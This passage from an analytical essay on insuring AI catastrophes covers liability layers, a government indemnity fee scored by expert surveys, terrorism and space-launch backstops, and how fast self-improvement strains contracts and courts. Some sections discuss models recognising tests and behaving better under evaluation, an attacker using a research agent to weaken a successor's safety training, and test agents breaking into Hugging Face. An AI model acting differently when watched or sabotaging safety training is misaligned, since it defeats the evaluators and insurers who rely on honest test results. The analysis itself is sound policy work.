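Stetler's pool differs from the Price-Anderson Act, which reserves the industry's money for rare disasters. The pool would have claims to study every year, so members could learn which precautions work. But ordinary insurers can already cover many recurring losses, and a catastrophe would pass from the private policy to the government without the industry sharing the cost. CSIS prefers an industry layer in the low tens of billions of dollars above about $500 million of private cover, with federal money only above that. The CSIS arrangement is better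 for catastrophes because sharing the cost gives developers a reason to police one another.

The next table applies a fuller set of layers to Developer A's $60 billion accident. In this example, A has a $300 million deductible, insurers and bond investors each provide $500 million, and a mutual of the five developers pays up to $15 billion without reinsurance.

| Source, in order of payment | Billions of dollars | Whose money it is |
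|---|---|---|
| Deductible | 0.3 | A's |
| Commercial insurance | 0.5 | Insurers' |
| Catastrophe bond | 0.5 | Investors' |
| Mutual | 15.0 | All five developers', $3 billion each |
| A's remaining assets | 16.7 | A's |
| Shared residual liability | 27.0 | The four rivals' |

A pays $20 billion in total, its rivals pay $39 billion, and everyone outside the industry pays $1 billion. Under Friedman's scheme alone, A would have paid the same amount and its rivals $40 billion, so all these layers have moved only $1 billion of the loss out of the industry. Their main benefits are that some victims get paid sooner and that insurers, investors and the mutual each have a reason to examine A before the accident.

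The order of the layers matters more for a smaller accident. If A caused $10 billion of damage, it would pay its deductible and a fifth of the mutual's bill, or about $2 billion in total. Without insurance it would have paid the full $10 billion, which it could afford. The mutual would have to inspect A well enough to make up for A's weaker incentive to prevent accidents. If A's own assets came before the mutual's money, A would keep its full incentive, but its rivals would have less reason to watch it unless the possible damage exceeded $20 billion.

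The largest entry in the table, the $27 billion from the four rivals, is also the least certain, because they might be unable to raise the money after a disaster that had frightened their investors and customers. If Congress limited their payments to keep them in business, as it does for reactor owners, the rest of the loss would fall on the victims or the state.

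## The state as insurer of last resort

When a disaster costs more than developers, insurers and investors can pay, the government usually pays some of the rest, whether or not it ever promised to. Trout and colleagues therefore describe the state as society's "de facto insurer of last resort". A government can announce in advance that it will not rescue anyone, but it will have strong reasons to break its word.

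Suppose an AI accident bankrupts a developer whose models run the payment systems of several large banks. Rescuing the company would cost $30 billion, and letting it fail would cost the economy $200 billion. Even a government that had promised never to rescue an AI company would be better off paying. Everyone can work this out beforehand, so the promise changes nobody's behaviour. It becomes even less believable as the economy depends more on AI. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch.

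How much moral hazard a government rescue creates depends on who is rescued. If the government pays only the victims, the developer's shareholders still lose everything, so the developer has no less reason to be careful. But a hospital that expects disaster relief has less reason to buy its own insurance or maintain backup systems, a problem known as charity hazard. If the government rescues the company, the developer also has less reason to be careful. Halving a 1% annual chance of ruin would normally save a developer worth $20 billion $100 million a year in expected losses, but only $50 million if it expected a rescue to preserve half its value. Its lenders would also charge less interest, because they would expect the government to repay them.

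### Trout's indemnity programme

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government make this guarantee explicit and charge for it. (He wrote the paper before he joined AIUC.) The state would indemnify developers by paying the damages they owed for disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for those disasters, as in his proposal for Critical AI Occurrences.

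Any developer that trained a model above a certain level of effective compute would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a survey of experts would supply the odds. In the simplest version, the fee would be the expected harm:

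*F = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …*

Here *p* is the probability of each disaster and *L* is the harm it would do. If a training run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion one, each would add $100 million to the fee, for a total of $200 million. A developer that could halve both risks would save $100 million, so it would spend up to that much to halve them.

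Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because the developer pays a predictable amount before anyone gets hurt. He thinks developers facing uncertain jury awards might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

The fee gives developers this incentive only if it reflects how careful they are. The federal government used to charge nuclear operators an indemnity fee equal to a fixed rate times the plant's maximum power output, so an owner could lower it only by building a smaller plant. Trout criticises that fee, but his own could have the same flaw. His sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute x". If the fee depended on compute alone, a developer with excellent containment would pay as much as one with none. The survey would have to cover each developer's precautions separately. Trout would also keep the fee scale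 fixed between surveys, perhaps for a year, so a new precaution might save the developer nothing until the next survey.

### Paying experts to be honest

The survey would go to independent experts, insurers, government agencies and developers. Developers know the most about their own models and can say how risky a model is without revealing how it works, but they also have the most to gain from lying.

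The government can't wait to see who was right, because most of the disasters in the survey will probably never happen. Trout would instead pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The first part of an expert's score is:

*ln(x/y)*

*x* is the share of experts who gave the same answer, and *y* is the geometric average of the shares that the experts predicted. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than the experts expected. The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

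Suppose experts are asked whether a certain disaster has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening. They all know that either 60% or 20% of them have seen evidence that would lead them to answer yes, and that the two cases are equally likely. An expert who has seen such evidence will think the 60% case three times as likely as the other, and will predict that half the group will answer yes. An expert who has not seen it will predict that a third will.

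If 60% answer yes, the average prediction is about 43%, so "yes" scores 0.34 and "no" scores −0.34. If only 20% answer yes, the average prediction is about 36%, so "yes" scores −0.59 and "no" scores 0.24. The experts do not know which case holds, but they can calculate each answer's expected score.

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who has seen worrying evidence | 0.11 | −0.19 |
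| Expert who has not | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both experts do better by telling the truth. What an expert has seen is a clue to what others have seen, so people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

This works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest, so Trout would keep developers to a small minority of respondents. A developer would still be tempted to lie, because if its answer counted for 1% of the survey, reporting no risk at all could cut a $200 million fee by about $2 million. If lying lost it 0.30 points, as it would the worried expert in the table, the government would have to pay more than $6.6 million per point to keep it honest.

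Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer would then lose its reason to understate the danger. But its answers would still affect its rivals' fees, so it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and only the survey payments would discourage that.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

If five of the 100 respondents were developers who agreed to report no risk, they would cut the fee by only about 5%. Trout would also fine them heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

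The other 95 respondents are a bigger worry. Some AI experts have worked for developers, own shares in them or hope for a job there. Others want to stop frontier AI and might agree to give high estimates. People in either group could care more about the size of the fee than about their survey payment. Trout would bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey, because such a poll would lead everyone to base their predictions on its results instead of on what they knew. A newspaper could still publish one.

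Honest experts can still be wrong. The scoring rule rewards them for reporting what they believe, so if they have all overlooked the same danger, the fee will not account for it. An insurer that overlooks a danger may eventually lose money, but the experts would keep their payments.

The fee would also depend heavily on how the agency combined the answers. Suppose 99 experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in a million and one expert puts it at 1 in 100. The median answer gives a fee of $1 million, and the mean gives a fee of $101 million. The outlier may be mistaken or may have noticed a risk the others missed, but the mean lets that one answer determine nearly the whole fee and the median ignores it. Trout is confident in the theory but accepts that the scoring rule needs more testing. A government could start by running the survey for a few years without charging anyone,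 to see how stable the answers were.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout recommends using the fees to pay for safety research, which each developer has too little reason to fund because its rivals share the benefits. He would let the developers choose the projects through quadratic financing. Each developer gives what it likes to a project, and the government tops up the total to:

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²*

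where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million and nobody else gives anything, the project receives only the $4 million. The rule therefore favours research that several developers find useful. It also rewards cheating, since a developer that secretly gave its $4 million through four separate companies would collect the extra $12 million.

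Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, because developers would choose research that lowered their fees. But developers might choose research that impressed the experts over research that made their models safer, or favor projects that also improved their products. The government would probably have to check for both.

Spending the fees also leaves no reserve for victims, so after a disaster the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to pay them. A reserve would cover only a small part of a trillion-dollar loss, but taxpayers should understand that they would be carrying the risk.

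### Why the fee is a tax when the risk is extinction

For smaller catastrophes, the programme is a form of insurance, since the developer pays a fee and the state pays the victims. It cannot insure against human extinction because, as Trout notes, governments could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe either. He says one could also see the programme as a Pigouvian tax, a tax set equal to the harm an activity does to other people.

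A tax can still make developers more careful. Unlike a commercial premium, the tax can reflect the risk of extinction, because the government can charge for any harm it chooses. This is the main advantage of Trout's proposal over private insurance.

Setting the amount of the fee is much harder. If the government valued lives as Weil does, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee for a single training run. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate, so the fee would act as a ban. A one-in-a-billion chance would add only $80 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and there will never be a record of past extinctions against which to check experts' estimates. A government that wanted to discourage the most dangerous training runs might do better to set a limit on risk and forbid any run that could not meet it.

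### Terrorism insurance after 2001

The United States already runs a large backstop for terrorism insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $14 billion in lives and $42 billion in property in 2026 dollars, and about $150 billion in total including lost economic output. Insurers had not charged properly for terrorism risk, and they rushed to exclude it from their policies. Many bank loans required borrowers to be insured, so the lack of cover held up major construction projects and grounded airlines.

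Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring insurers back to the terrorism insurance market. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. The programme covers total losses of up to $100 billion a year.

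Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in these premiums and then faces $1 billion in claims from an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all. The government pays the other $640 million.

The federal terrorism insurance backstop has never paid a claim, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). It expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension unanimously in September. The two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House version would raise the minimum loss for some acts of terrorism from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers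 against acts of terrorism* (2026).

Trout wants an expiry date for his AI programme, so that private companies take over the risk once they can. That safeguard can be weak, as Congress has renewed the terrorism programme four times. When it lapsed for about two weeks in 2014–15, some borrowers were technically in default on their loans, according to BOMA International (2026), a lobby group for property owners. Businesses that depend on a backstop will fight to keep it. Congress did gradually withdraw its money from the nuclear scheme, but only after making reactor owners pay instead.

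Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal cover, although the Treasury can recover some of its spending afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, but they don't say how much. The problem could easily be worse for AI, because a developer decides how dangerous its own model is, whereas the owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists from attacking it.

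### Indemnity for space launches

The federal backstop for commercial space launches is closer to what AI would need, because the company that benefits from it also creates the danger. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration calculates the largest loss that the public could reasonably suffer, leaving out accidents with less than about a one-in-ten-million chance. The company must carry insurance for that amount, up to a maximum of $500 million. If Congress approves the money, the government may cover losses above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (more than $3 billion today). The company is liable for anything beyond that.

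Launch companies pay no fee for the government's layer, but they have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy an expensive rocket, and the company cannot launch without a federal licence. American law requires no comparable licence to train a frontier model.

The FAA can also calculate its figure from the rocket's path, its fuel and the number of people living below. No agency could do the same for a model that thieves might copy or that might behave differently once released. An AI backstop could still use the same order of payment, with private insurance first, public money next and the company liable again for anything beyond that. That final liability would give a rich developer a reason to prevent the worst accidents.

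### Calls for an AI backstop in 2026

Some AI industry officials have called for a federal liability backstop, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers benefit when developers worry about liability.

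Trout and colleagues propose that private companies pay for the first layers of losses from an AI catastrophe and the government pay for the rest. In return, the government could demand better security, more disclosure and a contribution to the cost. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but delay it until there is enough data on AI losses to design it properly. The statute would define which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies it. Britain and the United States have already extended their terrorism insurance schemes to some cyberattacks, so a government can adapt a backstop to digital risks. CSIS acknowledges that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect a private market for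 AI cover to develop without help. It replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, with its own pricing model and government oversight. Its examples include medical risk-management tools and self-driving cars. These are odd candidates for a government scheme because their accidents will mostly be small, frequent and separate, which should make them the easiest AI losses for private insurers to cover. Public money would do more good if reserved for losses that could bankrupt insurers.

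The Trump administration has not responded publicly to these proposals. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that Congress should not give AI companies a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the labs wanted an exemption so that they could slow down together. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies, although OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability.

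Victims could claim compensation under a backstop, though taxpayers might pay it, whereas an exemption would prevent them from claiming from the developer. Someone who agrees with Bessent that liability makes developers careful could still support a backstop, as long as developers paid for it.

The administration is also relying on unclear law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough, and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. By November, officials on the White House AI task force were recommending that agencies ease liability to encourage companies to disclose AI incidents, Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

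### Would a free backstop cost nothing?

A government's promise to pay can change behaviour even if it is never used, so CSIS is wrong that an unused backstop would be free. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $60 billion accident, and the government promises to pay everything above $20 billion. The promise is worth $400 million a year. Halving the risk would save society $300 million a year. The table shows what the developer would save.

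| Developer's worth | Saving without the backstop | Saving with a free backstop |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1.1 trillion | $300 million | $100 million |

The smaller developer could not have paid more than $20 billion, so the backstop helps its victims without changing its incentives. The richer developer could have paid the whole $60 billion, so a free backstop removes two-thirds of its incentive to be careful. The government could avoid this by paying only after a developer had spent its own assets, or by charging a fee that fell when the developer took precautions.

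Refusing to create a backstop might not protect taxpayers, because voters would still expect the government to help after a disaster. The government would then be helping without having collected fees or imposed safety conditions in return.

### Who would set the fee?

Once a fee costs developers hundreds of millions of dollars, they will lobby to lower it. Surveying experts protects only one of the numbers that determine the fee, because officials would still choose the compute threshold, the survey questions, the respondents and the dollar value of the harm. If developers persuaded the agency to value a pandemic at $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, that part of the fee would fall by 90% even if the experts' answers stayed the same.

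The terrorism programme is a discouraging precedent. Banks, property owners and insurers have lobbied for its renewal, while the taxpayers who carry the risk are much less organised. After more than 20 years, insurers still pay no advance premium. Publishing the survey results and the formula would at least make it obvious when politicians had overruled them.

### Developers in other countries

An American fee would not apply to a company that trained its models in another country, though an accident there could still hurt Americans. The United States would probably help those victims without having collected anything from the developer. American companies might also move their training abroad to avoid the fee.

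The government could charge any developer that sells access to its models in the United States, wherever it trained them. This would work for companies that want American customers, but not for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download or one that uses a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory.

Other governments would have to charge similar fees to close the gap, but China is using insurance to get its companies to adopt AI faster. CSIS reports that four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. Beijing may therefore have little interest in a fee that would slow its developers down.

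## What rapid self-improvement would do to contracts and courts

Trout's proposed government fee would stay fixed between surveys, perhaps for a year, and private insurance policies usually run for twelve months. Lawsuits over serious accidents often take much longer. These timetables suit risks that change slowly. Frontier AI already changes quickly, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones, would make it change faster.

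### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The length of the tasks that coding agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI insurer AIUC. (Researchers measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it.)

The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration,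 and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

That estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the findings came out just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when it stood to gain from appearing to progress quickly. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

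Anthropic's own figures mostly measure activity. The company reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged, and that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from these figures that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, the pace of progress should probably have more than doubled, so either they are overestimating or something other than their time is limiting research.

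There is still no good evidence of a self-improvement loop that runs without people. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes from a survey of the research that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

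A November preprint reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself and raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

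AI progress at the pace researchers have already measured is fast enough to cause problems for annual contracts and slow courts. AI that improved itself without human involvement would make these problems much worse.

### A policy that outlasts the risk it priced

Trout and colleagues warn that a policyholder's risk will change materially before its policy comes up for renewal. If the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four months, a 12-month policy spans three doublings, so the insured system could handle tasks eight times as long by the time the policy expires. The table also shows a slower pace and a hypothetical faster one.

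| Doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |

Suppose an insurer sets its premium when a system's expected claims are running at $10 million a year, and those claims then rise in proportion to task length. If task length doubles every four months, the insurer should expect to pay about $34 million over the year.

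Claims may not rise in step with task length. AIUC, which admits its data are noisy, estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the number of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. On these figures, an insurer that charged a flat price would still have faced roughly twice as many incidents each year, and Trout and colleagues think the worst ones are getting more expensive. They would base premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI.

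The buyer has the opposite worry, because a policy limited to named models could become useless within months. Bloomberg Law advises companies to check whether a policy covers only the technology they have now or also the more capable systems they might deploy before it expires.

Insurers could sell monthly policies instead, so that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about 19% during each one. But a monthly policy wouldn't protect a developer from becoming uninsurable the next month. If a test went badly in March, the insurer could refuse to renew in April, before anyone had been hurt. Under a yearly policy, the insurer would have to keep covering the developer until the year ended.

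### Pricing from tests instead of past claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Trout and colleagues say that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set them. By then the insurer would be pricing one system from the failures of a much weaker one. They propose testing the current system instead. Simplified, their formula is:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)*

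Severity is the cost of a failure. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents and from red teaming, in which experts try to make the system do harm. Probability is how often the system fails in realistic trials, and exposure is how much the customer uses it. The adjustments account for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the chance that many policyholders' systems will fail at once.

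Suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a year, trials suggest one harmful failure per million tasks, and a failure costs $200,000 on average. Expected claims are $2 million. If the adjustments add half to that and the insurer wants a 10% margin, the premium is about $3.3 million. When a new version of the agent arrives, the insurer can rerun the trials and change the price before the first claim.

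Testing should work quite well for ordinary errors but works badly for disasters, because rare failures seldom appear in trials. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, an insurer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. Suppose the same agent also has a one-in-a-billion chance per task of causing a $10 billion disaster. This adds $100 million a year to the expected losses, 50 times as much as the ordinary errors, and the insurer would need about three billion clean trials to rule it out with 95% confidence. Red teaming might show that the disaster is possible, but not how likely it is.

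A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what models can do. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake, according to METR's *Notes*. The finding does not show that models act on what they notice, but an insurer would have to allow for the possibility that they do. If a model misbehaved in one real task in 1,000 but recognised nine-tenths of the trials and behaved perfectly in them, the insurer would measure a failure rate of one in 10,000. Running more trials would make the insurer more confident in that rate without correcting it, and it would charge a tenth of the right price.

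Trout and colleagues designed this method mainly for the many businesses that build on frontier models or use them. They expect much of it to apply to frontier developers too, but most of a developer's risk comes from the rare disasters for which trials are least informative.

### Monitoring between tests

Trout and colleagues want insurers to keep checking the companies they cover, because a good test result soon goes out of date. At first, an insurer would repeat its tests about every three months, audit the whole company once a year and give it time to fix any problems. A company that failed to fix them would pay more or lose its cover. Later, cloud companies and model developers would continuously send insurers data about each customer, such as which model it uses, whether it has switched off the safety filters and how often its agents move money.

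Experience with cyber insurance is somewhat encouraging. In a German survey, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with about 250% across the economy. Continuous monitoring may explain part of the difference, but the insured businesses may also have been more careful to begin with.

The arrangement has a serious weakness when the insured company is a frontier developer. An insurer can learn about a law firm's use of Claude from Anthropic, which has little reason to make the firm look good, but it would have to rely on Anthropic for information about Anthropic's own use. METR compared Anthropic's August public risk report with internal data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR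 (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. An insurer that based its price on either report would probably have charged too little.

Better access to AI companies' internal information would help. Anthropic gave METR data that the public has not seen, and it has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. An insurer could extend the proposal of Trout and colleagues by making access to those evaluators' findings a condition of cover. But the insurer's reinsurers and investors would want to see the findings too. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details could show other companies how to go faster, a risk that grows with each additional reader.

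Insurers may have to automate monitoring to keep up, as Trout and colleagues expect. But an insurer that used one model to examine another from the same developer could miss flaws that the two share.

### Cover that changes at a capability threshold

Trout counts it as a strength of insurance that insurers can change their prices and requirements as they learn more about a risk. An insurer could write such changes into the policy, so that the premium rises or the cover ends once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The clauses below are hypothetical.

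Suppose a $2 billion policy covers a developer whose chance of causing a loss that large is 0.1% a year, and a new model raises that chance to 2%. If the policy ended at that point, victims would lose their $2 billion of protection just as the risk became 20 times greater. If the policy continued at a new price, the fair premium would rise from $2 million to $40 million a year. Repricing is therefore better for victims. It also gives the developer a reason to make the new model safer before using it, although the richest developers could easily afford the $40 million.

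A legislature could combine the two. After a model crossed the threshold, the insurer would remain liable to victims for, say, 90 days, and the developer would have to agree on a new price with the insurer in that time or stop using the model. As with any insurance mandate, an insurer that was short of capital could stop a careful developer from operating by refusing to quote a price, so the state would need a way to review refusals.

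The two sides would also have to agree on when a model had crossed the contract's threshold. A clause might, for example, apply once a developer was improving its models at least twice as fast as before. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is just below that threshold, but other ways of analysing the same benchmarks put the figure well above or well below it, so each side could hire an expert who sincerely believed the answer that suited it.

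A similar dispute is already under way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. An insurance contract should name an outside evaluator and a test in advance, rather than let the policyholder judge whether it has crossed the threshold. The contract should also treat a refusal to be tested as crossing the threshold, so that a developer can't keep a cheap policy by avoiding the test.

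### Models that never leave the laboratory

According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased systems that the company used internally and that finished training between July and October 2026. A policy written in January that covered only a list of declared models could not have listed any of them.

Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who took control of one could subtly influence later systems. Suppose an attacker gets a research agent to weaken the next model's safety training, and 18 months later that model helps somebody poison a water supply. The victims would sue over a released product, but the failure happened inside the laboratory, perhaps under a different insurer's policy.

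Negligence law already applies to internal use when it hurts an outsider, as it did when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Product liability generally does not, because the developer has not put the model on the market. Weil's proposal for strict liability would help because it covers training as well as deployment. A statute could go further and make developers strictly liable for all harm to outsiders from models they use internally. If strict liability instead applied only to released models, a developer would have a reason to keep its most dangerous model inside the company and use it for research.

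Victims would still have to find out what had happened. Sarma and colleagues report that laboratories do not systematically disclose how much of their research AI carries out or how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and an insurer could demand the same summaries. It could also base premiums on the computing power that internal agents use, but agents tidying up code would then cost as much to insure as the same number of agents redesigning the company's safety training.

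### Proving a defect in a system that another system designed

In tort cases, courts usually look for a human decision to fault. A claimant alleging a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Tran argues that AI already strains this approach, because claimants cannot easily see how a system works or trace the harm to a particular failing. These claims will be harder to prove if no engineer chose the design.

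The Rio Times reports that, in an experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. If a developer let one model edit another in this way, and the edited model later told a patient to take a fatal dose of a drug, the company might be unable to explain what the edit did.

The claimant could still win. Usually the harm only has to be foreseeable in a general way, and a developer that lets AI alter its products can foresee that some alterations will go wrong. In California, AB 316 would also stop the developer from blaming the AI. The claimant could also name a precaution the developer failed to take. The researchers whose model edited its own weights want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself, so a developer that skipped this step would struggle to argue that it was far-fetched.

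If the developer has kept the version from before an edit, an expert can test whether the edit caused the harm by giving both versions the same question thousands of times. If only the edited version recommends a fatal dose, the edit probably caused the harm. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require version records and logs for similar reasons. The comparison is much less useful after hundreds of edits that affect one another, or if the developer has deleted the old versions.

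Several scholars whom Tran cites propose that courts presume an AI system was defective or dangerous unless the developer proves otherwise. This would give developers a reason to keep good records and use only designs they can explain. But a developer that does not understand its own system could never rebut the presumption, so the rule would in effect become strict liability. That may be the right result for catastrophic risks, but legislators should choose it openly. The human-approval rule also has a weakness, because a reviewer who has to approve 1,000 edits a day will soon approve them without reading them.

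### Lawsuits that outlive the defendant

Disputes over a disaster can last for years, as Merck's did, or for decades, as the lawsuits over Three Mile Island did. At the current pace, five years of litigation would span 15 doublings, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. By the time of a verdict, the developer might have gone bankrupt, merged with a rival or become many times richer, and the jury would be judging its conduct by the standards of a technology no longer in use.

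Delay also weakens deterrence, because a company can invest the money in the meantime. The table shows what a $10 billion judgment six years from now costs a developer today, ignoring any interest the court adds. The last column assumes a 10% chance each year that the developer collapses and pays nothing.

| Yearly return the developer can earn | Cost today if it survives | Cost today if it might collapse |
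|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 10% | $5.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 30% | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

If self-improvement made investment in AI extremely profitable, developers would have even more reason to drag out lawsuits against them. Courts could respond by adding interest to damages at a rate closer to what the developer earned.

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, however late the victims sue, whereas a claims-made policy covers only claims made while it is in force. If a model did harm in 2027 and the victims sued in 2029, a claims-made policy from 2027 would normally pay nothing, and by 2029 the developer might be unable to buy a new one. Compulsory cover for AI disasters should therefore be occurrence cover, or include a long period for late claims. Insurers will charge more for this because they will have to set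 money aside for years after the model is obsolete.

Even occurrence cover fails if the insurer no longer exists. The law could require a developer to put collateral in advance into a trust it could not draw on. This is a stricter version of Shavell's minimum asset requirement, and it secures the money the way a catastrophe bond does.

Collateral's weakness is its cost. If a developer keeps $2 billion of collateral in government bonds that pay 4% when it could earn 10% elsewhere, it gives up $120 million a year. If each year's collateral has to stay in the trust for six years while claims are settled, the collateral grows to $12 billion. A single $2 billion fund for all six years would be much cheaper, but the first accident could empty it. A large company could manage either, but a start-up might have to leave the business even if it was unusually careful.

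### When the disaster also hits the investments

Insurers pay claims partly from their investments, and an AI disaster could reduce the value of those investments just as claims begin. Trout and colleagues warn that even an insurer that sells no AI coverage could suffer if investors lost confidence in AI companies.

Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and expects to owe $80 billion, which leaves a surplus of $20 billion. It has sold AI cover that could cost it $10 billion, half of that surplus. It also holds $25 billion of shares, mostly in technology companies. If an AI disaster leads to $10 billion of claims and the shares fall by 40%, the insurer loses another $10 billion on the shares and has no surplus left.

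The obvious remedy is for insurers to hold the money for AI claims in cash and short-term government bonds. Regulators could also test whether an insurer would survive a large AI claim and a crash in technology shares together. These precautions lower the insurer's income and so raise premiums. They matter most for collateral. A developer should never be allowed to post its own shares, because they would be worth least when victims needed the money.

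Government bonds would be a far better choice than shares in the companies whose models might cause the harm, but they also carry some risk. If the state promised to cover the largest losses, it might have to borrow heavily after a disaster, and the bonds could lose value.

### Making AI systems liable themselves

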